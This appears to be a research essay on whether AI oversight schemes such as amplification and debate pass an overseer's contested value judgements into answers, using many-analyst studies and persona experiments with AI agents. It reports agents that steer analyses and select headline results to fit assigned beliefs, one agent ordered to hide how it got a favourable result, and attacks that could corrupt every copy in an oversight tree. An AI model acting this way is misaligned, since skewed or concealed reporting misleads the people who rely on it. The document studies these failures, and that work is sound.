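So far every answer has leaned by the same amount, which understates the benefit of amplification. A major reason to split a question is to reach pieces that somebody can check. Asked outright whether the pollutant rule is worthwhile, Hugh might rely on a general impression that regulations cost more than officials promise. Once he splits the question, one copy counts the power plants and another looks up the price of a filter, and his impression has little effect on their answers. If 15 of the 20 leaves are checkable facts with no lean, the other five contribute a total of 1, and the tree's answer is 73% instead of 98%. If Hugh's unaided judgement would have leaned by 2, the tree has halved his bias.

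Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing about some subtasks, but they think decomposition is still useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They say it is an open question how often this is true of alignment research. For policy questions, it probably depends on whether the answer rests mainly on facts, such as the price of filters, or on value judgments, such as how much the future matters.

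Biases can also cancel if they point in different directions. An overseer who distrusts all forecasts equally will discount the engineers' cost estimates along with the health studies. The effect of a general habit of mind builds up only if it favours the same side of the conclusion at most of the leaves.

Another advantage is that a copy who can't see the root question can't tilt an answer to suit it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a subquestion about when an event happened. The parent question might be whether the event caused the Great Depression or whether the Spanish flu caused the event, and the copy who looks up the date can't tell which. By his rough calculation, if each question splits into 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent when the chance of guessing the parent from it is at most 1 in 32. He wanted simple subquestions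 for a different reason, but the same property would guard against wishful thinking. It wouldn't affect a standing commitment, though. Hugh says 7% when a copy asks for the discount rate, whether or not he knows what the rate is for.

Christiano was concerned about a shared weakness. If a clever message can persuade one copy of him to sabotage the group, showing it to ten copies doesn't help, because it will persuade all ten. He hopes that even the simplest such message is fairly complicated. If so, a group could break every question into pieces too simple to contain one, and the group would be harder to corrupt than any member. He felt fairly safe assuming that a hundred million randomly generated questions wouldn't contain a successful attack on a careful overseer, but pretty unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

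If this works, a tree can remove a flaw that every copy shares, but only if the flaw's trigger is complicated. The trigger for a contested commitment can be very short. For example, splitting the pollutant question into simpler pieces directly produces the question "What is the right discount rate?", which is six words long.

### Reflection, critics and a written record

Supporters of amplification could reply that all these calculations treat Hugh's lean as fixed, when the purpose of the tree is to help him think better. The tree gives him far more time than he has alone, and he can ask a copy what a critic would say. It also leaves a written record that other people can inspect, unlike a judgement he makes in his head.

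*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the clearest statement of the hope that bias shrinks with more time to think. According to the FAQ, people who know they have biases and blind spots, actively look for them, and take even strange-seeming ideas seriously tend to reach similar conclusions in the long run, and those conclusions are correct. If Hugh and Hannah are both like this, their trees should give more similar answers as they grow, and a large enough tree would pass on little bias.

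The FAQ also raises a version of the opposite worry, that the reasoning an overseer approves of may contain "free variables", choices he would accept either way. An assistant who never tries to manipulate him could still lead him to almost any conclusion through how it settles those choices. The FAQ calls this potentially severe but doesn't treat it as fatal, partly because a very capable human assistant could do the same, and partly because more rational people can be led to a smaller range of conclusions. It speculates that some people may already be rational enough to end up with only correct beliefs after long reflection.

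How reassuring this is depends on why Hugh and Hannah disagree. If Hugh uses 7% because he has misunderstood what market interest rates measure, more thinking should fix it. If he really cares less about people who will live in 30 years, it is less clear what more thinking would correct. The 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis allowed both 3% and 7%, so even well-informed officials following the rules could use different rates. The FAQ also says that neither making centuries of philosophical progress nor solving the problem of specifying human values is a goal of the agenda. By that standard, an assistant that faithfully applied Hugh's 7% would be a success.

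Asking what a critic would say is more useful than it may sound. It is a good way to find omissions, and Hugh surely knows that some economists prefer a lower rate. The trouble is that one copy of Hugh writes the critic's case and another copy judges it. Suppose the first produces an argument 70% as strong as the one Hannah would have made, and the second gives it 70% of the weight it deserves. About half of her case then reaches the root, along with a note that Hugh has considered the objections. Hannah herself could have replied when he dismissed her best point. (Real opponents are the idea behind debate, which has its own experimental record.)

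The written record is the strongest part of the case. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for supervising how an AI system reaches an answer instead of judging it only by results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, even though nobody had watched a similar telescope unfold in space. Ought wants to trust AI answers on the same basis. In its example, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements looks for studies, checks each against a list of questions, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest.

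One item on that list is "Is the risk of bias below the threshold I'd accept?" Anyone reading the record can see that there was a threshold and ask what would happen if it were lower. A doctor who just said "the evidence is weak" would not reveal that threshold. Decomposition clearly makes reasoning more transparent in this sense. But Hugh also discarded the disputed study at this step, which looks no more controversial in the list than the question of whether the study was a randomised trial. A reader has to know which of many routine-looking steps to question, and after distillation the final user no longer has the steps.

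### Answers that support themselves

Another problem arises if copies can pass the same question around without ever settling it. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post about HCH, cousin_it pointed out that HCH is defined as a fixed point, a set of answers that stays the same when every copy consults the others. There may be many fixed points, and some could be weird. For example, HCH might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that a proof can't be communicated.

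Suppose Hugh asks a copy whether God exists. The copy says yes and adds that the proof won't fit in a message. Hugh trusts his copies, so he gives the same answer to whoever asked him. Every copy has then correctly predicted what every other copy will say, so the answer is stable, but "no" would be just as stable. Christiano conceded in this exchange that HCH has no unique answer if the questions never become easy enough. He added that if there is a bad solution, "you need to do work to rule it out", and that he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right answer.

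His concession doesn't apply to a tree in which Hugh passes on only smaller questions, as another commenter, Vaniver, proposed. Such a tree has just one result for a given Hugh, so a strange belief must come from Hugh himself. But moral and political questions seem unusually likely to produce subquestions that lead back to the original. To decide whether a tax is fair, Hugh might ask what reasonable people would accept, then who counts as reasonable, and then whether somebody who rejects this tax could qualify.

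Suppose Hugh does consult copies about the same question. Let a be the log-odds he would reach from his own reasons and x the log-odds that he and every copy report. If he gives weight w to the copy's answer and 1 − w to his own reasons, then x = wx + (1 − w)a. For any w below 1, the only solution is x = a, so he ends up with the opinion he would have reached alone. If w = 1, he defers completely and any x is a solution, including the one about God.

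If Hugh treats the copy's answer as extra evidence and adds it to his own, then x = a + wx, so x = a / (1 − w). With a lean of 0.2 and w = 0.95, x is 4, which is the same 98% as before. A tree with only 20 levels of consultation already produces 93%. Hugh's mistake is to count his copy's opinion as new evidence when the copy has the same reasons he does.

### A human who is wrong about a small share of questions

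One way to protect against an overseer's errors is to accept only conclusions that would hold even if a certain number of the overseer's judgements were wrong. The theory comes mainly from work on debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges the outcome. Like amplification, debate depends on human judgements at the leaves of a tree. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) has to assume that those judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the relevant questions.

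In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to weaken that assumption. He models the human as an oracle, H, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A verifier works through a tree of questions and consults H at the leaves. Running the whole verifier would take too much work, so the debate has to check its result using only part of the tree. The debate is guaranteed to reproduce the verifier's result, but this guarantee doesn't help if H is systematically wrong about something and the verifier can't work around the error.

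Irving therefore assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anyone knows which ones. One debater, Alice, defends a statement, and the other, Bob, attacks it. Irving adds a rule that Bob can pick any set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace H's answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when some argument for her statement is robust to that fraction of errors. Irving is less sure what happens with realistic debaters. Bob's set would be too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up.

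In the pollutant case, Bob would change the discount rate to 7% if Alice argued that the rule passes and to 3% if she argued that it fails, so she could establish neither conclusion. She might still be able to establish that the rule passes at 3% and fails at 7%, because that statement doesn't depend on which rate is right. Bob could then challenge the disputed study, and she would have to add a condition about that too. Irving designed the debate rule that allows these changes to deal with errors, but here it would force Alice to state the commitment openly, which is what is needed to prevent laundering.

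The difficulty is what counts as "all questions". Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally get, from the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the human. The two could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong, even though people are right about nearly everything they meet in ordinary life. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they are still assuming that humans answer most of them correctly.

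*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a related safeguard. Its running example is an AI agent doing quantitative social science. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers support it. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers do, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. If she says that two thirds do when there is in fact no majority, at least a quarter of the papers she cites don't support the assumption, and Bob can check papers at random until he is nearly certain to catch her.

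Both Hannah's tree and Hugh's would fail the sensitivity test, because a single leaf reverses each verdict. But the test can miss a shared bias. Suppose the human judge belongs to a school of economists who all accept a certain method, and the papers that shouldn't count all use it. Bob picks one and brings it to the judge, who approves it. He can do this a hundred times with the same result, because his one-in-four chance was of finding a paper the judge would reject. Li and colleagues acknowledge that all previous theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box, and they prove that no protocol that does so can substantially improve on theirs for the same class of problems.

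Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, dispense with the second debater but also need conclusions that survive a small fraction of wrong answers. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing would catch Hugh's error if he had misread the question, but not if he understood it and preferred 7%. Asking several people could catch that preference if they don't all share it, but then the tree would no longer have a single overseer.

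### Does an ideology behave like an error rate?

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions we would want to ask a human have no true answers to compare the human's with. Dai also doubted that many useful arguments would survive the rule. If ε is a fraction of all possible questions, Bob can rewrite every answer that bears on the topic, since any one topic covers only a tiny part of those questions.

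Irving replied that there are roughly two options. Sometimes more resources, such as a team with more expertise and time, produce more accurate answers. Comparing these with the ordinary answers gives some idea of ε, but this also requires knowing the distribution of questions, which is hard. Otherwise, developers could choose ε by what remains useful, raising it until the system stopped making progress on its task and then lowering it a bit. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing".

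Neither approach works well for contested commitments. A larger team with more time would catch Hugh's arithmetic mistakes, but if its members shared his time preference, they would confirm his 7% and the measured error on that question would be zero. Tuning for usefulness could be worse. A high ε stops the system from giving a plain yes or no on questions like the pollutant rule, and a developer who wants plain answers will see this as lost progress and lower ε until the system gives them again.

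The errors are also not distributed as the model assumes. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, objected that human mistakes have structure. Tiredness and haste produce mostly random errors, while manipulation produces errors in a predictable direction. Ideology seems closer to manipulation in this respect, and its errors concentrate on particular subjects. Hugh and Hannah might agree on 99% of the questions they meet in a year, including the price of filters and the way to the station, but in their first pair of trees they disagreed on one leaf out of six, or 17%, and that leaf decided the verdict. If Bob's allowance is 1% of everyday questions, he can rewrite every answer about discounting and block nearly any conclusion about the long term, whereas an allowance of 1% of the questions in the tree is too small for him to rewrite any.

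A more basic problem is deciding what counts as wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* improves on a single error rate by separating how often a check passes a false claim from how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. But Hugh can carry out every check correctly, and it isn't clear that "the discount rate should be 7%" is false. He and Hannah are each wrong about it by the other's standards. Without agreement on the right answer, ε has no definite value on the questions where we most need it.

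Measuring disagreement instead of error would avoid this. Anyone can measure how often Hugh and an equally competent Hannah give different answers, and how far apart their conclusions are, even though nobody can measure how often Hugh is wrong about time preference. Bob would then have a list of answers to rewrite without anyone having to decide who is right. This method would miss every commitment that Hugh and Hannah share, and it requires people with opposing views to work through the same question with the same evidence.

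## Human research teams with opposing views and the same data

Social scientists have come close to comparing how research teams with opposing views analyse the same data. In a many-analyst study, independent teams answer the same question from the same data, and the organisers compare their answers. An early study asked whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players, and 29 analyses of the same dataset gave results ranging from modestly negative to strongly positive. The reasoning, according to *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science by many-analyst studies*, is that the more the answers vary, the less a reader should rely on any one of them.

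A statistical analysis is a kind of decomposition. To find out whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state, researchers have to decide what counts as support, how to measure immigration, which countries and years to include, and which statistical model will combine the data. Each of these subquestions has several defensible answers, and methodologists call this room for choice "researcher degrees of freedom". The published paper typically gives one conclusion based on one set of choices, with perhaps a few checks.

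The comparison with amplification is imperfect. Everyone in a research team knows the root question and can see how the answer changes as they try different models, whereas a copy of Hugh deep in a tree may never learn what his answer is for. A team therefore has more opportunity to steer towards a result it likes. Because its members are different people rather than copies of one person, it is also more likely to catch a mistake that one of them would miss.

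### Seventy-three teams and one survey

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams a politically charged hypothesis to test, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from a long-running international survey in which respondents say whether the government should be responsible for reducing income differences and for providing jobs, health care, housing, and a decent standard of living for old people and the unemployed. For 31 mostly rich countries, the organisers added the immigrant share of the population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow).

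The organizers also removed some of the usual reasons to prefer one result by making everyone on a team that finished a coauthor, whatever the team found. Each team first reproduced results from a 2014 study that had mostly found no effect. It then designed the test it thought best and submitted a plan before running the test. At the start, the researchers had said whether they thought their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws.

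Seventy-one teams produced numerical results from 1,253 statistical models, no two of them identical. When each team is weighted equally, a little more than half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were negative and 17% were positive. The teams also wrote 89 conclusions (some gave one for stock and another for flow). They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and said the data couldn't test it in 12. The teams could revise their models after seeing everyone else's results, but none chose to.

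Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain the spread. They catalogued 166 decisions and team characteristics, and used the 107 that at least three teams shared. The research design explained 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and the researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%. About 95% remained unexplained. They write that many of the decisions were so small that researchers often don't notice making them.

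It is odd that the choices explain so little, since the result depends entirely on the data and the choices. This is probably because choices matter in combination. For example, Hugh's decision to discard the disputed study changed his verdict only at some discount rates, so anyone who looked at that decision alone would have underrated it. A later simulation with the immigration data supports this explanation, since combinations of choices explained much more than any single choice did.

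The figure of 1,253 results makes the teams' disagreement look bigger than it was. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams were testing several hypotheses. Immigration might affect support for pensions differently from support for job creation, and with six outcomes and at least two measures of immigration, it would be surprising if the results did not vary. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team. The review *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* left the study out because it wasn't clear which of a team's several estimates to count as its answer.

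In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) put the share of variation that lies between teams at 11.2%. They argue that this still matters because a published study usually becomes known for one conclusion, and the teams' conclusions differed widely. The effect sizes differed less. In *Reply to Mathur et al.*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agree with their critics that the effects were consistently small, and say they should have paid more attention to this.

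Engzell's objection is less reassuring for amplification than for social science, because a vague root question leaves the overseer to decide which precise question to answer. If one overseer examines pensions and another examines jobs, both can be right, but a user who asked about "social programmes" would get two different answers without being told why they differ.

### The gap between the camps

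Breznau and colleagues looked for a link between the teams' attitudes to immigration and their results, and didn't find one. Breznau later reached a different conclusion from the same data. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue that the earlier analysis held the teams' design choices fixed while looking for an effect of ideology, which would hide any effect that works through those choices. This is like checking whether Hugh and Hannah disagree about the pollutant rule after making both of them use 3%.

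This is right as a point of method, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two papers. Breznau and colleagues had also looked at the simple correlation between attitudes and results, without holding any design choices fixed, and that wasn't statistically significant either.

Borjas and Breznau sorted the 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total, into three camps based on the researchers' answers to the question about immigration laws. The scale ran from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nobody chose 0, and fewer than 8% chose 1 or 2. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half of its members chose 5 or 6. Because so few researchers chose low scores, one member who chose 1 or 2 was generally enough to make a team anti-immigration, and even so only nine teams were classified that way.

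The table combines figures from the paper and from Borjas and Breznau's supplementary materials. The estimated effect is the change in the probability of supporting government provision when the immigrant share rises by one percentage point. "Large" means in the top or bottom tenth of all estimates.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Average estimated effect | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
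| Large and significant negative estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large and significant positive estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Models that combine the survey questions into one outcome | 10% | 17% | 16% |
| Models that measure immigration as a stock | 58% | 47% | 50% |
| Models with a multilevel adjustment for country and year | 13% | 13% | 19% |
| Models that use all available countries | 24% | 47% | 25% |
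| Models that include the 2016 survey | 73% | 66% | 60% |
| Average referee score, in standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The averages are in the expected order, but the raw gap between the two most opposed camps is only 0.033. It grows to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, when Borjas and Breznau give each team equal weight and adjust for its academic disciplines, size, statistical skill and experience of the topic. They compare the larger gap to a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted results. They also say that the adjustment for discipline accounts for most of the increase.

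Borjas and Breznau trace much of the gap to five design choices, shown in the middle rows of the table. No single choice appears to reveal a team's ideology. Anti-immigration teams used the stock measure somewhat more often, and both pro- and anti-immigration teams used all the available countries about half as often as moderates did. The differences appear in how teams combined the choices. For each of the 58 combinations used, Borjas and Breznau averaged the results of all the models that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

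They then replaced each team's actual results with the averages for the combinations it had chosen. The gap between the camps was still 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. When they measured ideology by the proportion of each team's members on either side, the share was 54%. If the gap is real, most of it comes from decisions that a reader could find in the methods section but would probably see nothing wrong with.

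The 68% figure is partly an artifact of the method. If only one team used a particular combination of the five choices, the average for that combination is that team's own result, so the choices appear to explain it perfectly even if some other, unrecorded decision caused it.

The referee scores are an independent check on quality. Four or five other participants graded each design from a description, without knowing whose it was or what result it had produced, so they couldn't have been punishing results they disliked. Moderate teams got the best scores and pro-immigration teams the worst, although the pro-immigration teams scored highest for statistical skill. Borjas and Breznau suggest that the referees preferred conventional designs, which tended to reproduce the 2014 study's null result, and they note that an unconventional design may still be closer to the truth. The scores complicate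 any comparison with Hugh and Hannah, who are supposed to be equally competent. If the pro- and anti-immigration teams did design worse tests, the gap between their results may reflect quality as well as commitment.

### Four teams and a disputed coding decision

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but found that the link to ideology disappeared under reasonable changes to the analysis. Most seriously, they argue that the link depends on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

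The four teams dropped out of the estimate because of the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau sorted teams into categories, such as three-person teams made up mainly of sociologists, and gave each category its own baseline so they could compare teams within it. If a category contains only one team, the baseline equals that team's average result, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology. Its models are still included in the count of 1,253, which makes the loss easy to miss.

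Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently from the 2022 paper. (The difference in the outcome may be that the 2022 paper describes standardised effects, whereas the 2026 paper describes changes in probability.) Going back to the 2022 specifications also makes the effect of ideology indistinguishable from zero.

The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes more of the comment, in which Auspurg and Brüderl report estimating 84 models. The link was positive and significant in three: the version Borjas and Breznau preferred and two close variants. Auspurg and Brüderl also distrust suppression, a pattern in which two variables are almost unrelated until the analyst adds a control. Suppression can be genuine. Suppose economists were less favourable to immigration than sociologists but used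 methods that gave more positive estimates. The two tendencies would cancel out in the raw data, and a comparison within each discipline would reveal the effect of ideology. But suppression is rare and often indicates a badly specified model, so the analyst needs a reason to expect it. Auspurg and Brüderl say the paper gives none. Borjas and Breznau do argue that disciplines differ in both methods and politics, which is a good reason to adjust for discipline but doesn't explain why the adjustment should make the gap larger.

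In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and see nothing that requires a correction. They add that the original paper acknowledged its small sample and reliance on existing data. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) suggest that Auspurg and Brüderl may be the biased ones, because they have reanalysed more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That might be a reason to check their work carefully, but it doesn't identify a mistake in it, and people who reanalyse papers may well choose ones that already look doubtful.

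The better defence is in the supplementary materials, which repeat the analysis with two other ways of coding discipline. One has 28 categories for 71 teams, so it very likely leaves several teams alone in their categories and doesn't resolve the objection. The other uses only the discipline of each team's lead researcher, which gives six categories and should largely avoid the problem. With that coding, the gap is 0.068 (standard error 0.028), which is smaller than the headline figure but still significant at the 5% level. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend entirely on four teams, but it doesn't address the objections about suppression, the outcome and the weights.

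Each side can also point to a large number of models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found an effect significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. *The new rule in economics* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, mocks that threshold and notes that a table in the reply goes as far as 20%. The main gap of 0.085 has a p-value of 0.008, so it meets stricter thresholds too, but the separate differences between each outer camp and the moderates are significant only by the lenient standard. The counts settle little, because all 883 models draw on the same 71 teams, as do the 84 on the other side, so they are no more independent than answers from copies of Hugh.

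No third group appears to have published a reanalysis. The dispute is, in effect, a small many-analyst study with two teams. They had the same data and question but reached opposite conclusions because they coded disciplines, constructed the outcome and weighted the models differently. These differences explain the disagreement without assuming that either team was dishonest or even influenced by its politics.

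### What the data can support

On balance, the link between ideology and results is unproven. The blog post makes a stronger claim, suggesting that the study inadvertently showed no detectable bias. With each team weighted equally and no other adjustments, the supplementary materials report a gap of 0.05 between the outer camps, with a standard error of 0.03. This is compatible with no gap at all, and also with one larger than the published 0.085. Nine teams were too few to settle the matter. Some researchers may also have concealed their opposition to immigration because the organisers would see their answers, and this would make the camps less distinct.

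The result an ideologue would want is also open to question. Borjas and Breznau treat a positive effect of immigration on support for social programmes as the pro-immigration finding, because social scientists see such support as a sign of social cohesion. A commenter on the blog post objects that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to weaken the welfare state. The single question about immigration laws can't distinguish these libertarians from people on the left who favour immigration and want a larger welfare state.

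The dispute doesn't change the wide spread of results, and newer studies show a similar problem outside immigration research. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025) had 146 teams each estimate the effect of a policy. When they had few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. A larger project in *Nature*, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people independently reanalyse its data. In 34% of the reanalyses, the effect was close in size to the original, while 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Experts were no more likely than others to match the original result. Conclusions from observational data, which most policy questions depend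 on, held up less often than those from experiments.

These figures suggest that replacing one competent overseer with another could often change "there is an effect" to "the evidence is unclear", but would rarely reverse the answer. The cause needn't be political. It could be a preference for measuring immigration as a stock, which is also a contested commitment. An answer that depends on that preference without mentioning it has the same defect as one that depends on Hugh's time preference, although it probably worries people less.

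Even if the link to ideology had held up, it would have been only a correlation between teams' views on immigration law and their findings. Those views are associated with other traits. For example, pro-immigration teams scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on statistical skill than anti-immigration teams. A developer might be able to predict how the choice of overseer would shift the answer without knowing the cause, but would need to know it to remove the shift. If the shift came from training in a particular discipline, it could persist even with a panel of overseers balanced by political opinion.

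A study of this kind also lacks the baseline that the dependence test needs, because no team did the whole task twice. Breznau and colleagues say that the same researchers might have got different results at another time. Without that baseline, no one can tell how much of the difference between two teams reflects lasting commitments and how much reflects the ideas they happened to have at the time.

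Even a well-measured link between researchers' views and their results could have arisen in two ways. Researchers may have stopped looking once they had a result that fitted their views, which Borjas and Breznau offer as a benign interpretation. Or they may have brought lasting opinions about how to measure immigration and which countries to compare. Hiding the root question from the leaves would guard against the first but not the second. The data can't show which happened, because nobody recorded which models the teams tried and abandoned. Experimenters also can't randomly assign political views to human researchers, but they have done so with AI agents on the same immigration question.

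## AI agents assigned opposing beliefs

Experimenters can give an AI model the same data, change one paragraph of its instructions and compare the results. When that paragraph assigns the model a belief or outlook, researchers call it a persona. This method fills two gaps in the human evidence. Only the persona changes, so a difference in results can't come from another trait, such as statistical skill. Experimenters can also run each version many times to measure how much the answer varies when the persona stays the same, which is the baseline the dependence test needs.

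### One dataset, two personas

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned AI agents opposing beliefs on four questions that have divided human researchers. The agents had to estimate how immigration changes support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, whether teenagers who use social media have worse mental health, and whether body weight depends on the balance between two groups of gut bacteria. The immigration data came from the same international survey that the 73 human teams used.

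Miao and colleagues gave one of two personas to agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, using 20 agents per persona on each question. The anti-immigration persona wanted tougher laws, worried about the cost of immigrants to the welfare system, and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The pro-immigration persona wanted laws relaxed and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. Both persona descriptions ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither specified a result to look for. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its headline finding.

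On immigration, the average headline estimate was 0.020 higher among the pro-immigration agents. That is, the two camps differed by 2 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. This is a big disagreement by the standards of the data, since the median estimate across all the agents' models was only −0.0017. Opposing personas also produced diverging results on the other three questions. (These figures leave out the minority of reports that failed a review for serious methodological errors.)

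Miao and colleagues put the equivalent gap among human teams at 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. That percentage is uncertain because the human gap is in dispute, though the dispute doesn't affect the agents' gap. Miao and colleagues also sorted 42 human teams by how strongly the teams believed the hypothesis, whereas Borjas and Breznau sorted them by their views on immigration law.

The two groups of agents differed even more in how certain their results appeared. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant when its z-statistic is more than about 2 from zero. The two groups' z-statistics were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. This gap may matter more than the size of the estimates in hiding an overseer's ideology behind apparently neutral answers, because readers tend to trust a highly significant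 result.

In another version of the experiment, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained. With so few combinations, shuffled figures will line up with attitudes by chance in some places and years, and an agent that tries 100 models can find those patterns. The personas could therefore disagree even when there was no real effect.

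### Exploration and selection

Unlike the organisers of the human study, Miao and colleagues had a log of every model, including the ones each agent abandoned.

In the first round, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened from round to round as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, which Miao and colleagues call exploration. Selection, the choice of a headline finding, widened it further, because the model an agent picked favoured its persona's side more, on average, than the models in its last round did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

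The agents' notes give an example of exploration. Two agents with opposing personas fitted almost the same simple regression, pooling all the countries, and both found small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded a consistent negative effect. The pro-immigration agent wrote that other differences between countries had probably distorted the comparison, and decided to look at changes within each country instead. A good referee might well have raised the same objection, but it applied just as much to the anti-immigration agent's regression, and that agent accepted the estimate without question.

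The pro-immigration agent's remedy was to adjust for fixed differences between countries. Across the 4,392 immigration models that passed review, this adjustment made a positive estimate somewhat less likely, so it wasn't a good way to get the result the agent's persona favoured. This suggests that the agents questioned results that didn't fit and kept trying other methods, rather than beginning with a list of methods that would suit their side.

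Over many rounds, assigning the agents opposing beliefs led them towards methods that suited those beliefs. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Using the stock of immigrants cut the odds of a positive estimate by almost 90%, while using the flow multiplied them by about five. Pro-immigration agents had roughly twice the odds of using the flow and were less likely to use the stock. Either measure is easy to defend, so a reader who saw only the final choice would have little reason to object.

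Selective reporting can create a large gap between agents when they have many results to choose from. Suppose two agents have the same 100 independent, normally distributed estimates. The highest will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average and the lowest about 2.5 below it. If one agent reports the highest and the other the lowest, their answers will be about 5 standard deviations apart even though they agree on every calculation. The actual agents differed by less. The middle 95% of their immigration estimates spanned 0.040, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the gap of 0.020 between the camps was about 2 standard deviations.

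### A larger experiment with a smaller effect

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used two Claude models and two Qwen models to run 4,946 analyses across three datasets. These were the football referee data from the early many-analyst study, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. With the surveys, the agents had to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely.

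One of the five personas was neutral, one suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was already convinced that it was true. The fourth was told to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The fifth was told the same, but was also ordered to get the most favourable result possible, in an instruction ending "I DONT CARE HOW", and not to mention this in the report.

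The share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported rose steadily from the sceptical persona to the fifth persona. The gap between the two was 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming trial. An automatic audit of the runs narrowed these gaps but did not remove them.

These figures, the ones people are most likely to quote, have limited bearing on laundering because they compare a sceptic with an agent ordered to find support. An overseer who gave such orders would be dishonest, whereas Hugh and Hannah are sincere. A better comparison for them is between the sceptical and convinced personas, where Bertran and colleagues found a modest difference. On the football data and the programming trial, the p-values from both personas were largely indistinguishable from those of the neutral one.

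### Why belief mattered in one experiment and not the other

A third experiment used the immigration data but got a result more like that of Bertran and colleagues, which makes the disagreement easier to analyse. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with no persona, and 20 times each as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief changed some of the agents' methods, but the average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

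| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Immigration and three other topics | Football, programming trial, election surveys | Immigration |
| Quantity to estimate | Agent's choice, except in one check | Fixed in advance | Agent's choice |
| Search | Ten rounds, with a reminder of the persona in each | One session | One session, with a written plan |
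| Comparison | Opposing beliefs | Opposing beliefs | One belief against none |
| Main outcome | One headline estimate per agent | Verdict and p-value | Average of all estimates, and verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Large | Modest | None detected |

One possible explanation is that Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate. An agent that can't switch its measure of immigration from stock to flow, or its outcome from pensions to jobs, has fewer ways to reach a result that matches its assigned belief. This probably contributed, but it can't be the full explanation, because Miao and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with a fixed measure and a fixed outcome and still found a gap between the personas.

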